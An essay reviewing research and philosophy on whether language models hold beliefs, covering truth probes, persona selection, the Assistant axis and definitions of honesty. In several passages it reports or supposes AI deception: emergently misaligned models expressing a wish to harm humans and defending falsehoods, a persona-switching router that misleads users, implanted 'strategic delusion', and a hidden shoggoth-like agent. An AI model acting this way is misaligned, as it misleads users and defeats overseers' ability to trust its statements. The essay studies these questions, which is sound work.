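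The truth direction itself rotated after emergent misalignment. In Llama, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58, where 1 means no change, compared with 0.97 after fine-tuning on a character. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each altered model. The old probe showed an even larger shift on denials of atrocities, so the result does not depend on using the new probes. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a character points the model to one it already contains, in line with the persona selection hypothesis, while emergent misalignment changes how the model represents the world.

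That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the two kinds of model faced different claims. The amount of training does not account for the difference. When both were fine-tuned on the same number of examples, a model trained to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace defended 3% of her era's errors, while the misaligned model defended 46% of its false claims. But misaligned models defended many kinds of falsehoods, including mundane ones about geography that the probe still classed as false, so some of what looks like conviction may be a general tendency not to retract false statements.

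### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gemma's reading reversed after a conversation about chakras, while Llama's barely changed when it played Darwin. The studies differ in so many ways that both results can be correct.

As far as the conversation showed, Gemma had already made a series of related claims in its own name. Llama was speaking as someone else, and its prompt didn't mention the specific errors the researchers tested. The weak effect of the labelled story also suggests that this difference matters, as does Slocum and colleagues' finding that a model could learn to pretend a claim was true without adopting it afterwards.

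The researchers also took their readings at different points in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues took theirs at the word "Yes" or "No" in the Assistant's turn, where the network may represent whether the current speaker should give that answer. Sturgeon and colleagues took theirs at the end of a user's statement that the character hasn't endorsed. They report that placing the statement in the model's own turn made no significant difference, so position alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

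The two studies also trained their probes on different data. Lampinen and colleagues used answers to questions in a chat, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues used plain statements without a chat template. Probes trained on plain statements don't always transfer to chats. In Llama, such a probe ranked true statements in a chat above false ones with an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56, but did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30. Some of Sturgeon and colleagues' figures, including the lower one for character training and those for the biographical facts, come from layer 30, so they deserve less weight.

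von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, came closest to settling the matter. They gave three models short prompts for 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The models answered about 1,500 questions both in character and as the Assistant, and the researchers kept only questions on which the Assistant was right and the character wrong. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could not tell them apart by the prompt. The table gives each probe's AUC, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rank the character's answers above the Assistant's.

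| What the probe learned from | Llama 3.3 70B, different prompts | Llama, same character prompt | Gemma 3 27B, different prompts | Gemma, same character prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.840 | 0.823 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.982 | 0.201 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.962 | 0.595 |
| Facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.900 |

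The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data included cases where the system prompt said to answer "No" to everything, the user asked whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" was still labeled true. Without those cases, probes often learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions instead of whether it was true. In one test, the instructions were to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. On Llama, nearly all the earlier probes tended to rank a wrong sum in square brackets above the correct 13 in round ones.

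The new probe was tested on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues studied, and took its readings in the Assistant's turn, so neither that model nor that position is enough to reverse a well-trained probe. True and false answers remain easy to tell apart under a short character prompt, although the probe scored only 0.693 for Gemma's wizard. Fictional worlds were the hardest case in all three models, possibly because the training data describe them so fully and consistently.

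The conversation itself is therefore the most likely cause of the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues' second probe was also trained on cases where truth conflicted with instructions, and it still reversed. But the two probes differed in their training data and in the exact token they read, and von Klinski and colleagues did not test long conversations.

A decisive experiment would use one model and one set of claims with settled answers. Researchers would get the model to state the false answers through a one-line character prompt and through a long conversation, with a labelled story as a comparison. They would apply both kinds of probe at the end of a user's statement, at the Assistant's "Yes" or "No", and at the end of its reply. Then they would challenge the model and ask it questions that depend on the claims.

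If the reading reversed only in the Assistant's answers and the model soon abandoned its claims, the direction would seem to track the role the model is playing. If the reading also reversed for the user's statements, and the model went on to defend the claims and reason from them, the conversation would have changed what the model treats as true, at least while the conversation lasted. The quick swings in Gemma's debate with itself make the first outcome more likely. Slocum and colleagues' prompted claims already combine a reversed reading with weak commitment.

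### Does a truth probe measure belief?

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann doubted that any of these methods could identify what a model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, as Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, they found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has found truth. The objection also applies to probes trained on labelled data. For simple facts, the true statement is usually also the more probable one, the one most people accept and the one an obedient assistant would give, so a probe may have learned any of these properties instead of truth.

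One response is to build tests in which these properties do not coincide. Von Klinski and colleagues did this for obedience and for probability, using a game that gave points for wrong answers until the model expected them. A third test resembles the experiments with Alice. The prompt describes Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe trained on simple facts in chat format ranked Nora's answer above the right one every time, while the same kind of probe on the newer Gemma 4 31B ranked the right answer higher every time. Using labels therefore did not remove the problem that Farquhar and colleagues described, though it appeared in only one of these two models.

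The researchers' own probe passed all three tests, but passing them doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in other conditions. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe also passed, with scores of at least 0.99, and then scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Some other property must have caused the low score, and nobody has yet identified it.

A second reply is to look for agreement between probes and behaviour, as Slocum and Sturgeon and their colleagues did. There is more reason to call a claim a belief if the model also maintains it when challenged and uses it in later answers than if it only scores as true on a probe. Agreement is harder to interpret when it is as weak as a correlation of 0.21. Behaviour can also mislead, since a model may defend a claim only because it tends not to back down.

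It is also hard to tell whether a probe tracks the facts or the model's view of them. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the Assistant got wrong, so the two always match in their data. Slocum and colleagues separated them by training models on documents that supported false claims. The ordinary probe then classed most of those claims as true, except the ones that contradict basic knowledge, which counts against the suspicion that probes only detect what is true. But the probe did the same when a prompt supplied the falsehood and the model would abandon it under pressure. It seems to measure what the model treats as true at that moment, which may not be a settled belief.

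Farquhar and colleagues don't think the word "belief" matters much. They would like access to whatever in the weights allows the model to make successful predictions about the world. But training a probe with labels requires examples of the knowledge encoded in the model, and researchers can supply only what they know themselves or think the model encodes. They would have no labels for knowledge that only the model contains.

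## Whether the Assistant has beliefs of its own

The Assistant is a character, at least in the sense that a network produces its lines, but experiments on role-play usually treat its answers as the model's own and other characters' answers as performance. If the Assistant is only a character, its answer about the aether may show no more about what the network treats as true than the answer the network gives as Darwin.

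### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a base model implicitly contains many hypotheses about the "Assistant" in a dialogue, who might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training supplies evidence about which of them is right. When it rewards a reply y to an input x, the network gives more weight to the personas that would have replied that way:

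P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | persona, x)

Training performs the same calculation as speaker inference, except that the result stays in the weights. A range of possible Assistants still remains after training, and each conversation narrows it further. For instance, a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant grants harmful requests is strong evidence that this Assistant grants all requests. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting what an AI system will do by asking what the Assistant, as the network models it, would do.

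Marks and colleagues accept that post-training teaches the network some new things. No persona in the text it first trained on knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so the network had to learn that the Assistant knows it. The network also sometimes breaks character. When a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, the reply continued a Python script. The network may also play the Assistant badly, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does.

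### Evidence from training and from activations

If post-training selects a character, training on one habit should make the Assistant more like the kind of person who has that habit. Marks and colleagues cite several experiments in which this happened. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a desire to harm humans. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for example that the US had 38 states. Another model learned from documents that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had seen no examples of this.

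An example with invented numbers shows how the insecure code could have this effect. Suppose the network gives a 97% probability to a competent, well-meaning Assistant, 2% to a careless one and 1% to a malicious one, and that these add an unrequested security hole 0.1%, 5% and 50% of the time, respectively. After one such reply, the probability of the malicious Assistant rises from 1% to about 72%, which is 0.005 / (0.00097 + 0.001 + 0.005). If the user had asked for insecure code and all three were equally likely to supply it, the probabilities would not change. In practice, adding such a request to the training prompts, a technique called inoculation prompting, does prevent the broad misbehaviour.

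However, this result depends on the starting probabilities. If the careless Assistant starts at 30% and the well-meaning one at 69%, the malicious one rises only to 24%, and carelessness becomes the best explanation. If the experiments had found no broad misbehaviour, someone could have explained that too, by pointing out how many programmers are careless. The persona selection model predicts the direction of such effects better than their size, and it would be more convincing if it had predicted them before anyone ran the experiments.

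Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that each tend to respond to one concept. One feature in Claude Opus 4.5 responds both when the Assistant fails to reveal something it knows and when characters in stories conceal their thoughts. In GPT-4o, a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters strongly controls emergent misalignment. Networks therefore seem to represent the Assistant with concepts they also use for other characters.

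The feature for concealment bears most directly on honesty, because it suggests that the network can represent the Assistant as thinking one thing and saying another, though it doesn't show what the concealed thought is. Marks and colleagues also warn that features shared with the base model may be easier to interpret, which would bias the evidence towards those features. Post-training creates some new features, under 1% in one study, and these often concern things like refusals and responses to false information.

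### The Assistant axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines where the Assistant sits among the characters a network can play. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The models answered the same 240 questions in each role, with five system prompts per role. The researchers averaged the activations for each role over the responses that fitted it, then found the direction along which these averages varied most. This direction was much the same in all three models, with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultants' end.

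They then defined the Assistant axis more directly, as

v = mean(h | default Assistant) − mean(h | other roles)

where h is the network's activations. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made models more likely to lose themselves in a role. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. With a moderate push, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

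The axis seems to come largely from the base model. Lu and colleagues computed it in the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the activations of the base versions as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. They conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters, and that post-training adds associations such as being an AI.

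Post-training holds the network only loosely at the Assistant end of the axis. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one.

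Models that had moved away from the Assistant in one turn were more likely to give harmful answers in the next (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum, τ, for the activations' position along the axis:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

This moves the position back up when it falls below τ and otherwise changes nothing. Applying it to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a dangerous persona, without lowering the models' scores on ordinary tests.

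A position on this axis shows how much a model is acting like the Assistant, not what it treats as true. Lu and colleagues did not test whether Qwen still represented Alibaba as its developer while claiming to come from São Paulo. Drift may also have contributed to the reversed truth readings in Gemma, since one of those conversations was about a model's consciousness. However, neither study measured both drift and truth readings.

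### What may lie behind the character

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else in the network could have aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities without committing to any.

At one extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system or a neutral simulation engine, and the Assistant is like a person inside the simulation. The engine has no goals of its own, as in janus's account of simulators. A looser version of this view allows small additions to the engine, such as a filter that keeps sexual content out of the text.

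At the other end is the view that the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. Its goals may be nothing like a human's, and it plays the Assistant only as long as doing so serves those goals. Knowing the Assistant perfectly would then not be enough to predict the system, because the creature could override or drop the character.

Several possibilities lie between these. The network might simulate a human-like actor who plays the Assistant, either faithfully or with an agenda. It might simulate a whole story, such as one in which a helpful Assistant gradually becomes corrupt without planning to. Or post-training might add a simple router that selects which persona speaks. A network trained to keep users engaged could learn to switch personas until one held the user's attention, even if no persona had that aim.

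A router could also deceive users without any persona lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can voice Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer well in general but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about the Olympics. In that second case, Alice wouldn't be answering those questions, and Bob would be telling the truth when he said he didn't know.

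Marks and colleagues report an experiment that counts against the purest form of the simulation view. A user tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task. If the coin lands heads, Claude will get a probability puzzle, which it likes, and if it lands tails, Claude will have to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. The network continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the outcome Claude preferred, while its base model gave each outcome about 50%.

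A pure predictor has no reason to predict that coins will land in the Assistant's favour. If a post-trained model does predict this, the network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, which would fit the shoggoth view. It may instead have learned to predict stories in which things go well for the Assistant. Or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters the network plays, which would fit the operating system view. Post-trained models mostly behave like base models when they continue text outside a chat, and Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth. They expect that much more post-training could produce agency that does not belong to any persona.

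### Predicting a mistaken persona

A character's false statement could have different causes, depending on what produces the character. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which someone says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have made the mistake deliberately, may have believed it too and so been unable to write a better-informed character, or may have had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message in the digits. Only the last possibility would count against the persona selection model. When an assistant miscounts the letter R in "strawberry", the most likely explanation is that the network can't count the letters either.

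The sentence alone doesn't show whether the mistake was intended, but an intended mistake should disappear when the same network speaks as someone better informed. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note posted online, describes a test of this kind, designed to find out whether the network predicts what the Qwen3 character would say, errors included, or is that character and acts on everything the network knows.

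The researchers generated about 20,000 documents for each false claim and trained the network on them together with twice as many web pages. One set of documents stated that Qwen wrongly believes a certain enzyme complex works without lipoic acid, and also gave the correct fact. The researchers then asked eight questions about Qwen's supposed error and eight about the enzyme itself. They repeated the questions under five system prompts, including one that named the model as Qwen, one that named it as Claude and one that told it to role-play Qwen. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 for the false belief.

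If the network were predicting Qwen, it should make the error when the prompt names Qwen and avoid it when the prompt names Claude. If it were simply Qwen, it should give the right answer under both names, because Qwen values honesty and the network has learned that the claim is false. The prompt naming Claude is a necessary control because Slocum and colleagues had found that models can absorb a claim from documents that call it false. A model that had done so would make the error under any name.

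Under every prompt, the network learned that Qwen was supposed to have the false belief. It stated the belief as fact more often when speaking as Qwen, and most often when told to role-play Qwen. In one answer, it invented a chemical mechanism to explain why lipoic acid was unnecessary. As Claude, it said lipoic acid was essential. So the same weights could produce both the mistake and the correction, much as an author can write a character who believes something the author knows is false.

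However, the effect was moderate, and weak for most beliefs that could hurt a user, such as a false claim about when a toxic gas forms. Even among harmless claims, one about haemoglobin showed hardly any effect, and the model stated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under Claude's name as under Qwen's. The effect did not appear when the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them. When the model reasoned in writing first, the false belief took more than 3,000 training steps to reach a score it otherwise reached within 500.

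Another test resembled the case of Alice and Bob. The researchers taught the network about events in 2025, and also that Qwen's knowledge ended in October 2024. When asked about these events, the network declined to answer 5% of the time as Qwen, 17% when told to role-play Qwen and 2% as Claude. Before it learned the facts, it had declined 36% to 56% of the time. After learning them, it usually gave them to users, even when answering as Qwen, whose knowledge was supposed to end earlier.

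The researchers call this a negative result overall, because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They conclude that the model behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly well described as just being Qwen. They also think the name in the system prompt may have worked as an instruction to play a part. If so, even the moderate effect would be little evidence about the network's normal state. To check, they propose training the identity into the model and then asking the questions without a system prompt.

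A commenter objected that the weakness of the effect may be misleading too. Post-training could have left the predictor intact and added a filter for false or harmful statements, so that the network still predicts a mistaken Qwen but the filter blocks most of the mistakes. The researchers replied that the claims they tested were much more obscure than the poison-gas example they had used to explain the design. The commenter answered that a general filter for falsehoods would catch obscure ones as well, and suggested testing preferences such as favourite colours, which are neither true nor false.

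One of the study's smaller experiments comes close to this. After training on documents saying that Qwen often uses the name "Thorne", the model began to do so when prompted as Qwen but not otherwise. This result fits the commenter's idea, since a filter for falsehoods wouldn't block a name, but it fits ordinary role-play equally well.

### Kennedy and the Assistant

The philosopher David Chalmers disagrees that the Assistant is just another role. In an exchange on Twitter, retold in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, he wrote that Claude "doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant". Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, asked what Chalmers would say about a transcript in which John F. Kennedy gives his year of birth. The network produces Kennedy's line the same way it produces the Assistant's, and it seems odd to say that the network realizes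 Kennedy. Lindsey added that whether post-training makes the Assistant different is an empirical question, and that much of the evidence suggests it doesn't.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* sides with Chalmers, arguing that the Assistant character describes the system that is speaking better than the Kennedy character does. A model that took itself to be Kennedy would find that it couldn't telephone his wife or sign a cheque, as the real Kennedy could, and that it understood nearly every common human language and programming language. A model that takes itself to be the Assistant finds the users, files and Python interpreters that an AI assistant would expect. The model can therefore discover from its own outputs and abilities that it isn't Kennedy, but not that it isn't the Assistant.

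The Assistant can discover that it is wrong about some details of itself. Marks and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and how a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blazer. They think the network was drawing on human characters in both cases. The self-modelling argument implies that the Assistant should remain the same character after experience corrects such errors, whereas very little of the Kennedy character would survive having its errors corrected.

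This experience could come from reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and observes the results. Base models are also trained on a lot of text about how language models work, and a network may be able to use its own internal states as evidence. Developers can still freely choose many of the Assistant's traits, including its name. But *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* predicts that if developers told a model it was Kennedy and then trained it on many coding tasks, it would be hard to end up with a system that still models itself as a 1960s president. This experiment would be a good test of Lindsey's question.

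The finding that networks use the same features for the Assistant as for other characters is less of a problem for the argument. A man who came to believe he was Jesus would probably keep using most of the same mental representations, with a small change in who he thought he was. Researchers could easily miss a similar change in a network.

One commenter replied that the argument conflates the network with the character. An accurate network would represent itself as something that can voice many personas and that training has tuned towards one of them. It could also predict that a rational Kennedy would be baffled by a Python interpreter, without being baffled itself. That Kennedy fails as the network's description of itself would then not mean that the Assistant is the network.

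The weaker claim that the Assistant has a special status has better support. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the Assistant a privileged persona because it is stable and recurs across conversations, but notes that the "evil" persona of emergent misalignment recurs too. The drop in entropy on a model's own text is also strongest for the Assistant, but it occurs with other characters. Some of the dispute may be about words, since Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use the language of role-play in different and possibly contradictory ways.

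The Kennedy argument concerns beliefs about oneself, but a similar argument applies to ordinary facts. Training that rewards the Assistant for solving problems favors a character that uses everything the network has learned, so any difference between the character's knowledge and the network's should shrink. This is consistent with the model's tendency to share its knowledge of 2025 even when speaking as Qwen. The difference would not shrink where training rewards a false answer, as with the 2024 Olympics.

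### Where a belief could sit

These views differ on whose belief is expressed when a model generates Qwen's claim that the enzyme doesn't need lipoic acid. On the operating system view, the belief belongs to the character, Qwen, so the claim is false but matches what Qwen believes. The network contains both the correct fact and the fact that Qwen is mistaken, but only as information for simulating Qwen.

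If there is an actor behind the character, the actor may know the truth and have its own beliefs. On the shoggoth view, the network itself may have beliefs, and what its characters say is poor evidence of them. Even if Qwen, Claude and Darwin all agreed on a claim, the network might represent that claim as false and be using all three to assert it. With a router, each persona can believe what it says while the choice of persona keeps the user from learning the truth, so examining Bob's beliefs would never reveal the deception about the Olympics.

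The self-modelling argument suggests that the Assistant's beliefs are closer to the network's, at least where experience can correct them. The Assistant's beliefs about its own abilities would then also be the system's best estimate of those abilities. By contrast, Qwen's error about the enzyme would more plausibly be role-play by the network.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers attributes quasi-beliefs to a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation. The term leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs. In his view, the user is talking to this entity rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. A conversation with Qwen and one with Claude could then involve opposite quasi-beliefs about the enzyme, although the same weights produced both.

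*Fictionalism about Personas* argues that personas are fictional characters that the model generates, so Qwen believes something about lipoic acid only in the sense that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. The network does not hold the belief either. On this view, researchers should distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters. If a probe detects the right answer while Qwen gives the wrong one, that is a fact about the network, and showing that anyone had lied would require a further argument.

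## Whose beliefs an honest answer must match

A network can represent one answer while Qwen gives another, but this mismatch alone does not make Qwen's answer a lie. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people lie when they tell someone else something they believe is false and intend that person to believe it. Pepp, in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum*, discusses a version in which the liar also intends the listener to believe the claim because the liar has made it.

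Suppose a car dealer tells a customer that a car has had one owner, though he knows it has had four. The dealer is the speaker, and he asserts something he believes is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting something as claiming that it is the case.

If a chat model tells the customer the same thing, the speaker might be the network, the Assistant, a character called Dave from the sales team, or the dealership. Probes have not settled whether the first three have beliefs. Philosophers also disagree about whether a model's output is ever an assertion.

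### Three roles in one speaker

Goffman (1981), in *Forms of Talk*, divided the speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses them and the sentiments they express. The principal is the person whose position the words state and who is committed to it. In ordinary talk one person fills all three roles, but they can also be split among three people. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004), in *Participation*, give the example of a press secretary who speaks words that a speech writer composed and for which the head of state is responsible.

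People also quote others when they speak. Goodwin (2007), in *Interactive Footing*, analysed a recording in which Ann tells friends about visiting a couple's new house. Her husband, Don, had asked the couple whether they were able to pick the wallpaper or had to accept it. When Ann repeats his question, she is the animator, but Don is its author and principal. Goffman calls someone quoted in this way a figure. Ann laughs as she quotes Don, so she conveys his question and her opinion of it at the same time.

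A model that writes as Darwin is somewhat like Ann. The network composes the words and, with the software around it, produces them, but they state Darwin's position. When the same network answers as the Assistant, it still composes and produces the words, but it is less clear who the principal is.

This matters because honesty concerns the person whose beliefs the words express. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define an honest system as one that states only what it believes. If we name the believer, X, and count only assertions, so that pretence doesn't qualify, the definition becomes

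honest(X): for every statement S, asserts(S) ⇒ believes(X, S)

The beliefs that an honest answer must match could be those of the network, the Assistant, whichever voice is speaking, or the company or person who deploys the model. A fifth option is to ignore beliefs and judge the statements by whether they are true or misleading.

### What makes something a performance

A line in a play is a performative assertion, not a sincere one, because the speaker and the audience both understand that it is not in the speaker's own voice. Philosophers and poets have long argued over whether fiction is a kind of lying. Marsili's *Fictions That Don't Tell the Truth* contrasts David Hume, who thought all writers of fiction are liars, with the poet Philip Sidney, who argued in a passage Marsili quotes that poets don't lie because they never affirm anything.

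Sidney's defence works only if the audience knows that it is hearing a poet, so the speaker's intention isn't enough. Goodwin criticises Goffman for describing speakers in detail but treating hearers as simple. In Goodwin's example, Ann told a story that quoted Don, who was sitting next to her. Don moved into position just before she quoted him, and his face matched her laughter as it grew. He was keeping track of which words were hers and which were his, and helping to show the others how to take them.

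In a chat, the shared understanding usually comes from the user's request or from an announcement by the model. It doesn't last indefinitely. Evans and colleagues point out that if an AI system announces a story, this would not normally excuse a falsehood a week later, when the listener would naturally think the story was over. The understanding also applies only to the people who reached it. If a user forwards Darwin's remarks about the aether to a friend without explaining them, the friend hasn't agreed to any performance. The user can also end the understanding by breaking off to ask whether the aether really exists. Unless that question is obviously part of the game, the user no longer wants Darwin's opinion.

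A performance can contain sincere claims even when the audience knows it is a performance. Marsili notes that fiction sometimes appears to make claims about the actual world, and can spread historical misconceptions that way. A student who interviews a model playing Darwin for a history project won't conclude that the aether exists, but may well conclude that Darwin believed in it. If the model has Darwin claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, it misleads the student about Darwin, even if it has announced the role-play.

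### Whether a model can assert anything

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, fine-tuning can give a model's outputs the function of informing people, whereas a base model's outputs may only have the function of being probable. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words, such as asking, warning and pretending. People worry when a chatbot invents a fact, but not when it invents one for a story they requested, which suggests they take only the first as an assertion. Third, chatbots often defend their claims, give reasons for them and withdraw them when shown to be wrong.

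They then set out four objections:

- Chatbots may not understand the words they produce, especially words for colours or feelings.
- They may lack beliefs and intentions. A person can say "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" just to test a microphone, and a column of ants could spell it out by accident. Neither asserts it.
- Assertion may require thinking about the listener's mind. On Paul Grice's account, speakers intend the listener to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition.
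- Assertion has rules, and a chatbot may not be the sort of thing that the rules can bind.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the last of these in *AI assertion*. They argue that an entity can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing things and the people it deals with can sanction it. Base models fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet it but fail the second.

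Williams and Bayne explain the second requirement as follows: listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the last condition with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings, and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. The thermometer responds to a loss of credibility, but the reports don't punish it because it has no interests. They think the same is true of current chatbots, which would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for them.

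This account of assertion may be right, but it is a poor guide to when a false answer matters. The customer is misinformed about the car whether or not the chatbot has anything to lose. If a chatbot's statements aren't assertions, it can't lie about the car, and we need another word for giving the customer a false answer.

Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters. They compare them in some respects to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did that day. The toddler has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only partly. They think that models may likewise have partial understanding and somewhat belief-like states. They also see hints of intentions in "function vectors", internal states that represent a task such as translating into Spanish. Researchers can start or interrupt the task by changing these states. If Williams and Bayne are right,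 a model could also be dishonest to a degree. The philosophers Green and Michel, whom they quote, doubt that this makes sense, because an utterance either is a promise or an assertion or it isn't.

Other philosophers take more extreme positions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a model's text has no meaning, while *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that it has. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that the text is literally meaningless, but that users treat it as meaningful in a kind of make-believe and can still learn about the world from it. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop. In a talk abstract, Marsili suggests that people disagree because there are several conceptions of assertion, and a model's words satisfy some of them better than others.

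We can use the definitions of honesty before this dispute is settled. They can serve as requirements for a system whose words people rely on, even if those words turn out not to be assertions in the full sense.

### The network

On one definition, a model is honest if it asserts only what its network represents as true. The best argument for this definition is that every character draws on the same network. If the network has learned that an enzyme needs lipoic acid and Qwen says it doesn't, the user has received worse information than the system could have given. A network that switches from Alice to Bob for questions about the 2024 Olympics also counts as dishonest under this definition, because the network has the information that Bob lacks.

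Andreas raised the main objection, which is that the network may have no belief to match. Some truth probes' readings also reverse during a conversation, so the same sentence could count as honest or dishonest depending on the probe.

Williams and Bayne reply that belief can come in degrees. They cite Marks and Tegmark, who made Llama models treat false statements as true by shifting their activations along a truth direction. A state that tracks truth and affects what a model does is at least somewhat like a belief. Evans and colleagues expect a good method for attributing beliefs to find beliefs that predict a system's competent behaviour and correspond to the computations behind what it does. This standard is reasonable, but a probe that works only on short prompts wouldn't meet it.

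Another difficulty is that the network composes Darwin's lines and the Assistant's in the same way, so something else must mark the Assistant's as sincere and Darwin's as a performance. The network's own voice can't do this if, as Shanahan and colleagues argue, the network has none. In practice, researchers treat what the Assistant says outside a role-play as sincere. The definition therefore compares the Assistant's statements with the network's beliefs.

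### The Assistant

It may be simpler to require the Assistant's assertions to match its own beliefs. The Assistant is the character users address, and it recurs from one conversation to the next, giving reasons and admitting mistakes. It can have beliefs in the way that people in a story do. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a base model continues a story about Linda, who asks David to recommend her for a job without knowing that he wants it himself. Following the plot requires attributing beliefs to both of them.

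But a developer can influence what the Assistant believes. Evans and colleagues warn of "strategic delusion", in which training rewards both honesty and a particular false statement, so the system comes to believe the statement. A developer could also cause this deliberately. The car dealership might train its Assistant to believe that every car on the lot has had only one owner. The Assistant's answers would then all be honest even though many would be false.

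A defender of the definition can answer that this happens to people too. If a manager lies to a salesman, the salesman is honest when he repeats the lie, and the manager is to blame. On this view, the Assistant's honesty is worth having but doesn't make the dealership's system trustworthy.

This is a good answer as long as the belief is stable, but it is less convincing if the Assistant believes the car had one owner when it talks to customers and four when it estimates repair costs for the dealership. Evans and colleagues consider such temporary beliefs especially dangerous, because they mislead users while causing the system few problems. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model used an implanted claim in other tasks, and similar tests could help expose temporary beliefs.

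### The current voice

Another possibility is that a statement is honest if it matches the beliefs of whichever character is speaking. Darwin would then be honest if he said the aether exists, but he would be lying if he denied sailing on the *Beagle*.

Shanahan and colleagues make the best case for this view. They distinguish three ways people say false things: making something up, repeating a false belief in good faith, and setting out to deceive. They argue that only the first applies literally to a chatbot, because the other two require beliefs or intentions. But a chatbot can play a character who is mistaken or who lies.

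They also suggest how to distinguish these cases using behaviour alone. Regenerating the answer can expose an invention, as in the World Cup example, but it doesn't always expose a lie, because a deceptive character may give the same answer each time. Its answers should change, however, when the listener does.

In their example, a base model plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows only the car's mileage, and another knows only its age. The dealer has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, so someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations will hear two different stories. The test works only if the lie changes with the listener, because a dealer who tells everyone that the car has had one owner will look just like a dealer who believes it.

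This definition is too easy to satisfy as a standard for chatbots, because a model can play a character who believes almost anything. A worried parent who asks about vaccines could get the forum poster's answer, and it would count as honest. Shanahan and colleagues themselves say that someone who had sent real money to a fraud would take little comfort in learning that the model was only playing a role.

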